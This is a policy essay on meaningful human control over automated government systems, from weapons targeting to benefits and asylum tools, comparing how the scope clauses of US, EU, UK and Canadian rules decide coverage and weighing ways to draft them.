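The most developed account of what a human has to contribute is a philosophical one, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may see good reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to act on it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A person manipulated by someone else may respond to reasons, but the process isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these two conditions to decisions that people make through machines.

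The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about the world. It must respond this way in hypothetical situations as well as the actual one. For example, it would indicate children in a building if there were any, and would not if there were none. A classifier that told wolves from huskies could give correct answers and still fail this condition, because it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

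The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

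Neither condition requires a human in the loop. Some scholars hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper procedures for planning and approving targets are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the first view as a general requirement, because someone can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. They also doubt that current procedures are enough, since a commander may not understand the weapon well enough to apply them. They don't think being in the loop is enough for control either.

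They apply the account beyond weapons, to all activities where basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake. Their main civilian example is the self-driving car. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve it or the city can give it a separate lane. A benefits agency could similarly use its program only for people with one employer and steady pay, and send everyone else to a caseworker. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that people now use the phrase "meaningful human control" in many contexts outside weapons.

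Tracking identifies the fault in two of the worst cases better than the loop terms do. The database behind the Minab strike would have described the site as military whether or not part of it had become a school, and Robodebt's averages would have been the same no matter when in the year a person earned the money. Tracing fits Lavender fairly well, if the reports are accurate. Whoever measured the error rate may have understood the system without feeling responsible for the bombings, while officers with 20 seconds per target could hardly understand why the system had chosen each one.

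The account is less helpful on what a government owes the people its systems affect. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who might be an engineer no claimant ever meets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals. Australian officials had legal advice that income averaging was unlawful, so some were arguably in a position to understand what they were doing. The families with false debts needed letters they could understand and a department that obeyed the tribunal's rulings, but the account's conditions require neither.

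### Notice, reasons and appeal instead

Those who reject extension would point first to these protections. They can accept that someone must answer for a civilian decision and still think a rule written for weapons is the wrong way to achieve that. They would argue that the weapons rule makes sense because a target, unlike a claimant, has no opportunity to respond. A claimant usually knows more about her own income than any official does, so asking her is better than having another official review the file.

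Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose putting humans in the loop only on appeal. This resembles the row in the arithmetic where reviewers check only the doubtful outputs, except that the people affected choose which outputs are reviewed. If people with wrong results are more likely to appeal, the reviewer sees a higher proportion of errors, and the evidence those people bring should help her catch a larger share of them.

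Crootof and colleagues list ways to serve the goals of having humans in the loop without using them, though they do not reject the practice. Risk assessments, performance measures and audits can reduce errors. Agencies can disclose why they use a system and give reasons to the people it affects. Making companies bear the costs of harmful technology supports accountability, and a right to contest decisions supports dignity.

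Another argument is that human approval defeats the purpose of some newer systems. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts that oversight can work for narrow tools, where an officer judges whether an output makes sense in the wider context she knows. General-purpose AI automates her analysis, and checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the software was supposed to save. The paper concludes that an agency cannot have both the promised productivity and meaningful oversight of the same work.

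This seems right about an officer who must reconstruct a long intelligence summary from scratch, but it goes too far as a general claim, because checking often takes much less work than doing. If the summary says that a suspect was in Chicago on a certain day and links to the hotel record, she can verify it in a minute. An agency can also check a sample, or only the claims that would justify an arrest. The argument is stronger for agents, meaning software that carries out long tasks by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that approving each of their actions is impossible by construction, and that someone who only monitors them needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

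Proper notice and appeals would have helped the people in the Robodebt and Michigan cases a lot. The Dutch case is harder for this position, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, and an appeal gives little protection against a rule that the court upholds.

The position fails for targeting, where there is nobody to notify. It is weak for face matches because a wrongly arrested person gets a hearing only after the police have taken her to jail. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence before an arrest protects her earlier. Threat labels are also a problem, because if secrecy rules out notice, the person can't appeal, and the agency needs someone else to look for mistakes on the person's behalf. The position therefore works best for reversible decisions that the government can disclose, which include many but not all decisions outside weapons.

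### A different job in each domain

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields that give the human different roles. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person gives feedback that helps train the system. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that indiscriminate use of the loop metaphor obscures how people and machines reach decisions.

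Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the job first. They warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software is bad at unusual cases and people are good at them, and adds a person, without considering how the two will affect each other. The person may slow the software down and still not understand the unusual case. They identify nine roles that a human might have:

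- **Corrective:** catch factual errors, adjust a result to unusual circumstances, or counteract bias. Crootof and colleagues use Michigan's automated fraud findings as their warning about leaving this role out.
- **Resilience:** take over or stop the system when it malfunctions, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails.
- **Justificatory:** give reasons that the affected person can understand and challenge.
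- **Dignitary:** show respect by having a person deal with a person.
- **Accountability:** be legally or morally responsible for the result, with or without the power to change it.
- **Stand-in:** show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works.
- **Friction:** slow the system down, for example so that surveillance does not become too cheap.
- **Warm body:** keep a job for a human.
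- **Interface:** help people use the system, as a tax adviser does when she enters a client's details.

The person's role determines which powers they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains it may only need to know how the system reached it. Australia's home-care assessors meet the older person but cannot override the tool, so they cannot correct its errors. If the government wants them only to enter answers, they serve as an interface, and the law should not count them as a safeguard.

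Officials may not admit to some of these motives. Social Science Research Council (2026) reports that a growing number of bills include human-in-the-loop provisions for particular sectors, and that unions regard these provisions as vital protection against job losses. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but Crootof and colleagues warn that people often present it as error correction. A legislature that believes the error-correction argument may not ask whether better software would protect patients or claimants more.

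Crootof and colleagues apply this approach in detail to only a few of the cases, but it extends to the others fairly easily. Dignity is not at stake when a ship's gun shoots down a missile, so the person on board mainly needs a way to stop the gun if it malfunctions. In sentencing, Crootof and colleagues think the value of giving reasons and respecting dignity might justify a central role for a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. A planner who reviews a building as a possible target is there to correct errors, and needs recent evidence from outside the target database. An officer who reviews threat labels also corrects errors, but on behalf of people who can't speak for themselves, so she should not report to the team that made the labels. In a benefits office, the most valuable person may be the one who phones claimants, followed by the one who hears appeals.

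For police face recognition, they show how a regulator might work through the details. If the aim is to prevent false arrests, the regulator could require a minimum accuracy, test whether people can correct the system, train the reviewers, protect their jobs if they report problems, and audit the results. But they doubt that a reviewer would make the police more accountable or reduce racism in surveillance. If those are the main concerns, adding a reviewer may only make a bad program look better.

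Railroad rules offer a model of this kind of regulation. US regulators require designers of automatic train controls to limit how much information an operator must process, to give her timely feedback and to keep her from relying too much on the machine. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so that they can check those assumptions against experience. A benefits agency could likewise record that it expects reviewers to catch, say, 40% of errors, then measure whether they do.

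Assigning roles has drawbacks. Legislatures would have to write many rules instead of one general standard, which at least applies to uses nobody has thought of yet. An agency might also choose the role that is easiest to fill, such as a person to blame. Failure is harder to identify in courts and welfare offices than in railroads and reactors, where everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. Crootof and colleagues concede that checking whether a human has protected something as vague as fairness may be nearly impossible.

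One answer is to combine different kinds of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends three roles for people: approving a system and reviewing its overall performance, monitoring it while it runs, and making individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The weapons directive's testing and training duties would fit the first two in almost any agency. The third needs a rule for each domain, and the cases suggest making individual approval the default when an action is irreversible, waiting is safe, and the person affected has no chance to object first.

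## How scope clauses decide what a rule covers

Drafters who write a separate rule for each domain have to tie each rule's boundary to something officials can check. Existing rules mostly rely on five triggers: the kind of object, the effect on a person, the degree of automation, the level of impact, and the institution that runs the system. The choice of trigger matters because an agency can change some of these much more easily than others.

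### Five triggers

| Trigger | Where it appears | What officials must establish | A cheap way to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Directive 3000.09 | Whether the system is a weapon system | Keep the software separate from the launcher |
| Effect on a person | OMB's M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Claim that staff rely mainly on something else |
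| Degree of automation | Article 22 of the GDPR | Whether a person took a meaningful part | Add a reviewer |
| Level of impact | Canada's directive | How many points the system scores | Answer the questionnaire generously |
| Institution | National security exclusions | Who runs the system, and for what mission | Make the software part of a national security system |

Most rules apply only when more than one condition is met. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions with a significant effect, and M-25-21 applies only to significant effects outside national security systems. Each extra condition excludes systems the drafters did not want to regulate, but it also gives agencies another way to avoid the rule.

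Many rules also apply only to software that counts as AI. OMB's definition includes even a trained model with two inputs, but not a fixed formula. Jonas Schuett argues in "Defining the Scope of AI Regulations" (2023) that lawmakers should stop relying on the term "AI" and instead name the sources of risk, such as particular techniques, uses and capabilities. That approach would suit rules on benefits, because plain arithmetic produced Australia's false debts.

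A product's main purpose is another possible test. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo on federal purchasing, probably covers word-processing software that an agency uses primarily for its AI functions, but not an ordinary word processor that happens to suggest text. This test saves a lot of paperwork, but an asylum officer could draft refusals with the ordinary word processor too. M-25-21's coverage depends on how the agency uses the AI, so it might cover those refusals even if the purchasing memo does not cover the software.

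The institution trigger can be imprecise. The White House addressed NSPM-11 to a "national security enterprise" that includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", but the governance policy it ordered covers only national security systems. An asylum tool at the Department of Homeland Security might be part of the enterprise but not part of a national security system, in which case M-25-21 would still cover it.

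### Four systems under eleven rules

Suppose governments run four systems:

- **Target-nomination software** ranks buildings on a screen at a military headquarters. It has no direct link to a launcher, and a commander approves each target.
- **A cyber-defense agent** watches a military network and disconnects machines it considers compromised, without waiting for approval.
- **An asylum triage tool**, a trained model, sorts applications into a fast queue and a slow one. An officer decides every case.
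- **A benefits fraud score**, also a trained model, proposes suspensions. A caseworker approves nearly all of them after about 20 seconds each.

The entries below are based on the law as of early December 2026. They assume that a national agency in the rule's own jurisdiction runs each system and that the two military systems are national security systems.

| Rule | Target-nomination software | Cyber-defense agent | Asylum triage tool | Benefits fraud score |
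|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Directive 3000.09 | Disputed, probably not covered | No | No | No |
| US: Pentagon AI Ethical Principles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US: Pentagon software instruction | Yes, for its code | Yes, for its code | No | No |
| US: policy ordered by NSPM-11 | Unknown, no public text | Unknown, no public text | No | No |
| US: M-25-21 | No | No | Yes, but high-impact status disputed | Yes, probably high-impact |
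| US: DHS directive | No | No | Yes, but probably not its ban on relying solely on AI | No |
| Canada: automated decisions directive | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | No | No | Disputed | Probably, since the approval is nominal |
| EU: AI Act | No | No | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| UK: data protection law | No | No | Disputed | Probably, for the same reason as in the EU |
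| UK: JSP 936 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of the four systems falls under at least one rule, but the only rules that clearly cover the two American military systems are a set of principles with no approval stage and an instruction about software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the instruction applies to national security systems and to programs of any dollar value. According to MeriTalk, it treats AI-generated code as unverified input. An AI-generated list of targets isn't code, so this useful presumption doesn't cover it.

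The asylum entries depend on what the tool measures. OMB presumes that risk assessments of foreign nationals are high-impact if they are a principal basis for a decision. A tool that estimates the chance of fraud is plainly a risk assessment, but one that estimates how many hours a case will take may not be. In Europe, the dispute is over whether the choice of queue is itself a decision with a significant effect. There is a good argument that it is if applicants in the fast queue get less time to find evidence.

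Small changes to the assumptions can change which rule covers a system. If a civilian benefits agency ran the cyber-defense agent, M-25-21 would apply. If the agent also locked claimants out of their online accounts, it would probably be high-impact, because OMB's list includes controlling access to the computer systems through which people get benefits.

### Gaps, labels and borrowed protections

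The gap around targeting software may be unintentional. OMB had good reason to leave national security systems to other policies while the 2024 framework was in force. The exclusion remained after the framework ended, and the government has not published a replacement for the framework's rules.

An agency can also create a gap in coverage by dividing a task among several programs. OMB applies M-25-21 to each AI function, not to the whole information system around it. Suppose one program translates an asylum seeker's interview, another summarizes it, and a third puts the case in the fast queue. The agency could argue that no single program is a principal basis for refusing her claim, even if the officer read nothing but their output. OMB partly anticipated this by listing translation that directly informs a decision, but its list has no general entry for summaries.

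#### Changing the label

Reclassifying a system is tempting when another label would bring much less work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones. The memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of reviewers receiving the information they need, but exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review.

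This is sensible for a sensor that only listens. But if the sensor automatically triggers a jammer, a mistake could bring down a friendly drone, so somebody needs to review the two together. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and connecting a sensor to a jammer ought to count as one.

The Department of Defense's weapons directive guards well against mislabeling because it requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. The label therefore has to stay accurate in the field. A civilian version could require managers to report when a tool the agency described as a second opinion starts to determine the outcome of most cases.

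The directive is weaker on the initial decision about whether a weapon needs senior review. A working group with members from the testing, legal and AI offices, among others, can advise on that decision, but only when the organization developing the weapon asks. A rule for unclear cases would help. In its guidance on AI inventories, OMB tells agencies that are unsure whether to report a use to "err on the side of inclusion". It could tell them to do the same when they are unsure whether a use is high-impact.

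#### Adding a nominal human

Of the five triggers, only the degree of automation lets an agency avoid the rule by adding a person. Suppose the fraud score leads to 50,000 suspensions a year. At 20 seconds each, a clerk can approve them all in about 278 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 25,000 hours, a year's work for about 14 full-time caseworkers. If the law treats both as human decisions, an agency that is short of money will choose the 20-second approvals.

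European regulators try to stop agencies from escaping a rule by hiring a clerk to take part in the decision. They ask whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful, which requires finding out what the clerk actually did. M-25-21 and Canada's directive mostly avoid this problem because they can apply however much a person is involved, so an agency gains nothing under either rule by hiring a clerk.

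#### Citing a rule outside its scope

People sometimes cite a rule as protection for something it does not cover. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* centers the argument over whether the government has appropriate guardrails for dropping bombs using AI on Directive 3000.09. The directive is only a partial answer, since it probably doesn't cover the headquarters software that proposes bombing targets.

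Official statements can make a rule seem to cover more than it does. When the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting in June 2026, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. He may well have meant it, but the human-judgment standard that his promise resembles does not apply to an agent that only advises. Similarly, the clause on human control in OpenAI's Pentagon contract has effect only where another rule already requires that control.

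### Why an excluded use can still be illegal

Other laws may still restrict what a scope clause leaves out. The weapons directive excludes mines, for example, but the United States is party to a protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that restricts how armed forces may use them. Targeting software may also fall outside the directive, but a commander who uses it must still follow the law of war.

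Civilian systems that fall outside a rule's scope are also still subject to other law. OMB states that M-25-21 does not supersede other federal policies and that agencies must continue to comply with applicable law. If an agency shows that its fraud score is not high-impact, it avoids the memo's minimum practices but still needs legal grounds to stop someone's payments, because American agencies generally need legal authority for what they do to people, not just the absence of a prohibition.

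A system excluded by a scope clause usually loses early scrutiny. Directive 3000.09 and M-25-21 mainly add to the older law a requirement to test software before it is used. The older law still lets a court cancel an unlawful debt after the letter goes out, and lets investigators examine a strike after people have died.

### The case for a narrow rule

A narrow rule can impose testable duties. The Pentagon's evaluators can check whether a drone stays within the area and time its commander set. It would be much harder to write one test for a drone, a payroll program and an intelligence summary. The directive's human-judgment standard is vague, but its testing and design duties are precise, and the drafters could write them because they had a limited class of machines in mind.

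It is also easier to tell who is responsible for a narrow rule. Requests for senior review go to a named office in the Pentagon, but the department's broader tenets for responsible AI have no comparable procedure. Officials on six of the ten projects GAO surveyed said they had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ. Officials also said that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply them, but the department has few such people.

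Finally, broad rules cause delay. Hegseth's counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, ExecutiveGov reports. That is reasonable for a base under drone attack. If every sensor and map program needed the same review as an autonomous weapon, reviewers would have less time for the weapons.

### The case against a narrow rule

The harm that a weapons rule addresses also occurs outside the rule's scope. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a September hearing of a congressional human rights commission, where witnesses worried about AI that shapes a strike while leaving a person formally responsible. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A caseworker reviewing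 a fraud score has the same kind of button as a commander reviewing a target list.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued at the hearing that other things matter about a system besides its degree of autonomy. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. These questions make sense for all four systems in the table, which suggests that at least some duties could apply to all four.

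Technology also changes faster than the categories used in rules. If several agents collect intelligence, rank targets and pass coordinates to a drone, it may be impossible to say where the weapon system begins. Under a rule that covers only weapon systems, officials must settle that question before they can discuss safety.

Defenders of narrow rules seem right about burdensome procedures such as senior review, which work only if there are few systems to review. Their argument is weaker for basic duties, such as keeping records or naming a responsible official, because these take little effort and do not depend on the type of machine.

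### Three ways to draft the boundary

#### Widen the weapons rule

The Pentagon could delete the exclusion for systems that are not weapons, but replacing it with a clause that covers software for identifying and ranking targets would be much better. If each of the department's more than 300 AI projects needed two senior reviews, the more than 600 reviews would take over two years at one per working day. Extending only the testing and design duties to targeting software would close the most serious gap without creating this backlog.

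Congress could instead define a rule's scope by the action taken. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a rule could apply from the listing of a target to the launch of a missile, if its wording covered the steps before launch.

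Neither version would do much for civilians at home. Even if the White House copied the directive into a government-wide order, an asylum seeker would be subject to a better-tested program but would gain no way to challenge it.

#### Write one rule with graded duties

A single rule could cover every government system and impose stricter duties where the likely harm is greater, as Canada does for administrative decisions. This leaves the fewest gaps. It also covers new uses without an amendment, and an agency can't avoid the rule by adding a clerk or moving the software to another office.

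But the drafters would have to rate very different systems on one scale. Missile defense and a planned airstrike would both get the top severity score, although only the airstrike can usually wait for approval. The scale would need exceptions for urgency, secrecy and war, and the result might be several rules in one document.

Wording that many parties must agree on also tends to be vague. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with Britain's JSP 936, which uses "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. If governments cannot agree on one phrase for military AI, a phrase that also had to cover AI used for pensions would probably be even vaguer.

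#### Write separate rules with a default

The third choice is to keep separate rules for weapons, immigration, benefits and other areas, and add a default for any system they don't cover. Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), a law and economics article, offers some support for this. He argues that detailed rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that arise often. Benefits decisions arise by the thousand, so they justify a detailed rule. A new kind of cyber agent may not justify one at first, and a general standard could govern it in the meantime.

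A short default could require the agency to name an official responsible for the system, record its purpose, test it with the people who will use it, and monitor the results. Someone would have to approve an action individually if it was irreversible, waiting was safe, and the person affected could not object first. The cyber-defense agent would then need a responsible official, tests and a way to reconnect machines, but nobody would have to approve each disconnection while an attack spread.

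Whether this worked would depend on four drafting details. The default must be at least as demanding as the basic duties in the specific rules, or agencies will try to classify their systems under it. Classification should depend on what staff do with the system, so that the duties change when the use changes. Someone outside the agency should be able to correct the classification. Any exclusion should last only as long as another rule covers the excluded system. If exclusions had been limited this way, the default would have applied to national security systems as soon as the 2024 framework ended.

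This choice seems the best of the three, though agencies would face overlapping rules and lawyers would argue about which one applied. Only the president or Congress could impose a default on both the Pentagon and civilian agencies. The 2024 framework came fairly close to such a default, but a new president ended it with a single sentence, so the default would be safer in a statute.
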